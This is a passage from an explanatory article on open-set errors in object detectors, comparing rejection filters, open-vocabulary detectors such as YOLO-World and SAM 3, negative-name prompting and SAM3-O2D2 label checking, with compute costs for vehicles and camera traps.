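| OCSI-Net | 38.6% | 19.8% | 40.5% | 13.0% |

OCSI-Net has the highest precision in three of the four tests. FCOS, a one-stage detector, does better on animals and is only about one point behind on vehicles. OCSI-Net's image model was trained on a huge image collection, which may have included pictures of the "unknown" species. With an older and weaker image model, the average for birds was still about 36%, so this advantage explains only part of the gain. The grouping step can also worsen results in a crowd, where it may put boxes on different objects into one group and give them the same decision.

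### After a rejection

If a system only deletes a rejected box, it turns an open-set error into an ignored object. The horse on the road then has no label. A system can instead keep the box and treat it as something that needs attention.

Joseph proposes asking a person for a label. While the detector learns the new classes, it also needs further training on the old ones. When ORE learned 20 new classes without any stored examples of the old ones, its mAP on the old classes fell to 8.7%. With at least 50 stored examples per class, mAP on those classes was 52.4%.

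However, most of the rejected boxes may contain familiar objects. With PLUM set as in the BDD100K comparison, about 85% of them would come from ordinary street scenes. A wildlife team could review these boxes later, but a driver would have no time to check them.

A vehicle can slow down instead, which gives its sensors more time and shortens the stopping distance. The same comparison implies about one rejected box per ordinary street photograph, so a vehicle can't brake for every one. It could respond only to boxes near its path, or wait until the filter has rejected the same object in several video frames. Lee and colleagues suggest combining evidence over frames in this way. The gain may be limited, because a filter that wrongly rejects a half-hidden pedestrian in one frame will probably do so again in the next.

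The system can also report a coarser class, as SpeciesNet does when it cannot identify the species. OCSI-Net does something similar in the bird test, where "unknown" means a bird of an unlisted species. A VOC detector that reported "animal" in doubtful cases would label the zebra and the elephant correctly. It would still mislabel the offshore drilling platform that one detector called a "boat", because a broader class such as "vehicle" doesn't fit it either.

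## Do detectors that take text prompts avoid the error?

An open-vocabulary detector takes its class names from a text prompt each time it runs. A user who expects zebras can add "zebra" to the prompt without retraining the detector. If the prompt omits it, the detector may still label a zebra as a horse, because it chooses only among the names in the prompt.

### How the detector matches names to regions

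YOLO-World, a fast open-vocabulary detector from 2024, is a typical example. As Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Open Vocabulary to Open World*, CLIP's text encoder converts each name in the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An image network computes an embedding of the same length for each region of the picture. Training on images paired with text has taught the two networks to give a picture of a horse and the word "horse" embeddings that point in similar directions. The detector compares a region's embedding r with a name's embedding t by their cosine similarity:

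s = (r · t) / (‖r‖ ‖t‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector converts this similarity into a confidence, often with a sigmoid, and reports the best-matching name if its confidence is above the threshold.

The table shows invented similarities for three regions. The confidence, in brackets, is the sigmoid of 50s − 11.

| Region | "horse" | "cow" | "dog" | "zebra", if added |
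|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.30 (0.98) | 0.22 (0.50) | 0.19 (0.18) | 0.25 (0.82) |
| Zebra | 0.26 (0.88) | 0.20 (0.27) | 0.18 (0.12) | 0.31 (0.99) |
| Wrench | 0.13 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.12 (0.01) |

With the prompt "horse, cow, dog" and a threshold of 0.6, the detector labels the zebra a horse and gives the wrench no label. Once the user adds "zebra" to the prompt, the zebra is labeled correctly with a score of 0.99. Its "horse" score stays at 0.88, because the sigmoid scores each name separately. With a softmax over the same similarities, multiplied by 50, adding "zebra" would lower the "horse" score from 0.94 to 0.08.

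The region's embedding is the same in both runs. It already contained the information the detector needed to recognise a zebra, but the first prompt did not include the label "zebra" for comparison.

### Tests with the right name missing

In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) ran seven open-vocabulary detectors twice each on 4,952 COCO images. The first prompt listed all 80 COCO classes, and the second left out every class labelled in the image. For a picture of a zebra, the second prompt still contained "horse" and "cow" but not "zebra".

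They pooled the correct detections from the first run with all the boxes from the second. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, only 6% to 22% of the boxes kept were correct, depending on the detector. With a threshold strict enough that 95% of the boxes kept were correct, even the best detector lost more than half of its correct detections.

The test also counts boxes on plain scenery as open-set errors, and it applies no minimum confidence. Two detectors made 1,485,600 errors each, which is exactly 300 per image and probably the maximum number of boxes they can return. The results at fixed thresholds are more informative, but they come from older detectors and an unusual mix in which every image appears once with its correct names missing.

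Li and colleagues tested YOLO-World on the benchmark that Joseph introduced with ORE. They prompted it with the 20 VOC class names and the word "object", which was meant to cover everything else.

| Detector | Open-set errors | Unknown objects found | mAP on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 10,459 | 4.9% | 56.0% |
| YOLO-World with "object" | 9,070 | 16.6% | 71.9% |
| YOLO-World with additions by Li and colleagues | 1,038 | 73.5% | 72.1% |

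YOLO-World was much more accurate than ORE on known classes but made only 13% fewer open-set errors. Li and colleagues explain that it tends to misname near unknowns, like the zebra in the example, and ignore far ones, like the wrench.

They made two additions. The first changes the embedding of "object" by subtracting the average direction of the known names:

w_U = w_0 − α w̄ / ‖w̄‖

Here w_0 is the embedding of "object", w̄ is the average embedding of the known class names, and α sets how much to subtract. The resulting embedding should match unfamiliar objects better than familiar ones. The second addition is a small network for each known class, which learns to map examples of that class close to a fixed point. If a region is mapped far from all these points, the detector labels it unknown even if it matches "horse".

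In a test on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes, the second addition, the class networks, prevented most of the errors. Ordinary YOLO-World made 12,316 errors. With the changed "object" embedding and known-name embeddings tuned to the driving pictures, it found far more unknown objects but made 18,241 errors. With the class networks and the plain word "object", it made 1,653. The class networks need labelled training images of the known classes, so this method is less convenient than using a text prompt alone.

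### Longer lists and negative names

Adding "zebra" to the prompt lets the detector name a zebra, but extra names can also cause new errors, as with the longer species lists for camera traps. When Miller and colleagues added words related to the existing classes to the lists of several image classifiers, the classifiers became less accurate on the original classes and worse at separating known images from unknown ones. Miller and colleagues did not repeat this test with detectors.

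SAM 3, a large model from Meta that finds and outlines whatever a short phrase names, has a similar weakness. In one example from *TAG* (2026), it outlined a cushion almost perfectly but labelled it "pillow". When the researchers restricted the names to classes present in each picture, the average overlap between predicted and correct areas rose by 47.2 percentage points on one dataset, even though the outlines stayed the same. A user can't do this without already knowing what is in the picture.

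Another option is to add names that the user does not want reported. If one of these negative names fits a region better than any requested name does, the software discards the box. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *NegAS*, compute

score = highest confidence for a requested name − highest confidence for a negative name

With "zebra" as a negative name, the zebra in the example scores 0.88 − 0.99 = −0.11 and the horse scores 0.98 − 0.82 = 0.16. If the only negative name is "wrench", with a confidence of 0.01 on both regions, the zebra scores 0.87 and is still labeled a horse.

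Zhang and colleagues chose the names by asking a language model for things that look like the known classes but differ in meaning. They also trained the prompt's wording on images of the known classes. The table gives YOLO-World's FPR95 (the share of boxes on unknown objects that it accepted) when the known classes are those in VOC.

| Negative names | Unknown objects from COCO | Unknown objects from OpenImages |
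|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 47.0% |
| Only "object" | 13.9% | 45.3% |
| 5 names | 12.4% | 38.7% |
| 10 names | 13.6% | 40.6% |
| 20 names | 9.9% | 23.3% |
| 30 names | 15.5% | 38.2% |

The word "object" made almost no difference. It describes both a horse and a zebra, so it does little to distinguish them. Twenty specific names helped a lot, but thirty did worse than twenty, so the benefit depends on which names are used. The chosen names were also closer in meaning to the unknown classes from COCO than to those from OpenImages, and the detector accepted more unknown objects from OpenImages.

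Even the result in the first row is far better than the 44% that PLUM accepted with Faster R-CNN on VOC and COCO. Unmodified Grounding DINO, another open-vocabulary detector, accepted 11.7%. The comparison is rough because the detectors draw different boxes. Training on many kinds of object probably gives open-vocabulary detectors features that separate a zebra from a horse even when the prompt contains only "horse".

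Random negative names are much less reliable. Miller and colleagues tried random embeddings and nonsense words such as "braxl". A hundred nonsense words improved one detector's separation of correct detections from errors but removed 15% of the correct detections. A hundred random embeddings removed all of another detector's errors but left only 371 of the 14,670 correct detections made by that detector, Detic.

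Some look-alikes are hard to exclude in words. *T-Rex-Omni* (2025) gives the example of dogs and muffins, and lets the user supply pictures of what the detector should reject.

### Is the named thing there at all?

SAM 3 has a separate output for this question. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, call it the presence token. It estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in the image, and the model multiplies this by each region's own score:

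final score = P(the thing is present) × P(this region matches, given that it is present)

Suppose someone prompts SAM 3 with "horse" on a picture of a lone zebra (all numbers here are invented). If the zebra's region scores 0.90 but the presence probability is only 0.10, the final score is their product, 0.09, and the model reports nothing. If a real horse stands beside the zebra, the presence probability correctly rises to 0.99, and the zebra's final score becomes 0.89. The presence score applies to the whole image, so it cannot prevent the error when the requested object and its look-alike appear together.

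The training examples seem to matter more than the presence token. Carion and colleagues scored how well the model judged whether a named thing was present, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Adding the token raised the score from 0.77 to 0.82. In a separate experiment, they added up to 30 "hard negatives" per image, which are phrases for absent things that the model is likely to report anyway. That raised the score from 0.44 to 0.68. Training a closed-set detector to treat unlisted objects as background applies the same principle.

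Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested whether such models reject misleading names. They edited photographs in three ways and had people check the 2,146 resulting images. They gave some objects the surface pattern of something else, such as a suitcase with giraffe markings, and used the prompt "giraffe". They put others in new surroundings, such as a teddy bear in snow, with the prompt "polar bear". They changed the material of the rest, such as a dove turned into crystal, with the prompt "living dove". The table shows how often each system accepted the wrong name.

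| System | Surface pattern | Surroundings | Material | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| OWLv2 with SAM | 7.0% | 25.5% | 62.7% | 23.6% |
| YOLO-World | 18.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 47.6% |
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 checked by GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

SAM 3 rejected most of the false patterns and surroundings, but YOLO-World accepted the wrong name in most pictures with changed surroundings. When GPT-5.5, a general AI model, checked SAM 3's results, errors over materials fell by more than half, but errors over surroundings rose slightly.

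These rates do not apply to ordinary photographs, because the researchers designed every picture and prompt to mislead. The material category is also the least like the zebra case. It requires the model to tell a real dove from a sculpture of one, and many users who ask for doves might want both.

### Using SAM 3 to check another detector

A large model can also check the labels of a smaller one. *SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) runs an ordinary closed-set detector, Deformable DETR, and then prompts SAM 3 with only the class names that the detector reported. If SAM 3 finds the same class in roughly the same place, with an IoU of at least 0.2, the method keeps the label. Otherwise it marks the object as unknown. In the paper's example, the detector reports a car and labels an elephant "cow". SAM 3 finds the car but no cow, so the elephant is marked as unknown.

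They compared this with RONIN, an earlier method from *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects through Class-Conditioned Inpainting*. RONIN removes the object from the picture, has an image generator paint the predicted class in its place, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The table gives the FPR95 of both methods.

| Known classes and source of unknown objects | RONIN | SAM3-O2D2 |
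|---|---|---|
| VOC, COCO | 25.4% | 6.6% |
| VOC, OpenImages | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| BDD100K, COCO | 26.0% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K, OpenImages | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| VOC, COCO images that can contain both known and unknown objects | 51.2% | 16.2% |

PLUM, using the same type of detector trained on VOC, accepted 43% of the unknown objects from COCO. The first four rows use the first 200 to 400 images of each set, but SAM3-O2D2 still accepted only 5.3% on the full BDD100K and COCO sets.

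The last row is closer to real use, and its share of accepted errors is more than twice that of the first row. One likely reason is that a real horse elsewhere in the picture makes "horse" a valid prompt, so the presence score can't rule out the error. SAM 3's box on the horse may also overlap the detector's box on a zebra beside it.

The check rejects very few correct detections, which is a major advantage over raising the confidence threshold. In the VOC and COCO test, it rejected 5% of the boxes on ordinary images. Of those 5 percentage points, 4.73 were mistakes by the detector and only 0.27 were real known objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm.

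SAM 3 can still make mistakes when checking labels. It confirmed a pineapple as a "potted plant" and rejected a chair, probably because the chair looked more like an armchair. The method wrongly accepted 21.7% of small unknown objects but only 3.7% of large ones, which matters on roads, where distant obstacles look small. SAM 3 also only checks existing boxes, so it can't recover objects that the first detector missed.

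### Seen but not asked for

A list of training classes can't define which objects are unknown to a model trained on images and text from the web. Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 with 4 million different phrases, so it has almost certainly seen images of zebras labeled "zebra". When it labels a zebra as a horse, the cause is usually that the prompt didn't include "zebra", that the model doesn't distinguish the two names well, or both. Miller and colleagues therefore define an unknown object for these models as one whose class is missing from the prompt, whatever the model saw in training.

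Adding a name to the prompt helps if the model already connects that name with the object, but it may not help with a specialised part or a product released after training. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) tested Grounding DINO and OWLv2 on equipment from data centres and concluded that web-scale training data does not cover the vocabulary for such parts. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), 16 people tried to describe 507 objects of 12 unfamiliar types so that Grounding DINO or Detic would find them. On 65.1% of the attempts, neither detector succeeded.

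The low error rates in the SAM3-O2D2 test may therefore understate how often SAM 3 mislabels new objects. COCO and OpenImages mostly contain common objects with common names. SAM 3 can reject "cow" for an elephant partly because it has learned what both animals look like. Nobody has shown that it would do as well with an animal or machine that was absent from its training data.

### Can a vehicle or a camera trap run the check?

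SAM3-O2D2 takes about 0.1 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. Encoding the image takes 63 milliseconds, and searching it adds 36 milliseconds for one class or 53 for three. RONIN takes at least 0.48 seconds. Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 alone takes 30 milliseconds per image on the newer H200.

A vehicle at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the delay for a single check is acceptable. The total workload is a bigger problem. Six cameras that each take 10 pictures per second would need about six A100s. The method skips images in which the detector reports nothing, but this would rarely reduce the workload because street scenes nearly always contain a car or a pedestrian.

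Görnhardt and colleagues suggest checking at most three classes per image, starting with those in which the detector is least confident, and accepting the rest. This would leave some of the most confident open-set errors unchecked. A vehicle could instead check only objects near its path, once each rather than in every frame. It would still need a second search to find objects that the first detector missed. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) found that open-vocabulary detectors located artificial road obstacles far better than Faster R-CNN did. But Grounding DINO repeatedly missed objects in certain parts of the picture, such as the lower right corner of one scene.

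A battery-powered camera has much tighter limits. One check takes about 4.3 trillion arithmetic operations, so a low-power chip that managed a trillion per second would need more than four seconds. An A100 can draw up to 400 watts, which works out to roughly 40 joules per check. Eight AA batteries store about 100,000 joules, enough for some 2,500 checks if nothing else used power, but they can't supply it fast enough to run an A100. A chip designed for cameras would use less energy, but no published test of SAM3-O2D2 measures how much.

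Wildlife researchers don't need the answer in the forest, however, so they can collect the memory cards and run the check on a shared computer, where one A100 could check 100,000 images in less than three hours. A security system can do the same with the few images its detector flags, since 0.1 seconds is negligible next to the minutes human reviewers need. A vehicle with no room for a second large model can still use a score such as PLUM from Lee and colleagues, which needs no other network but misses more errors.
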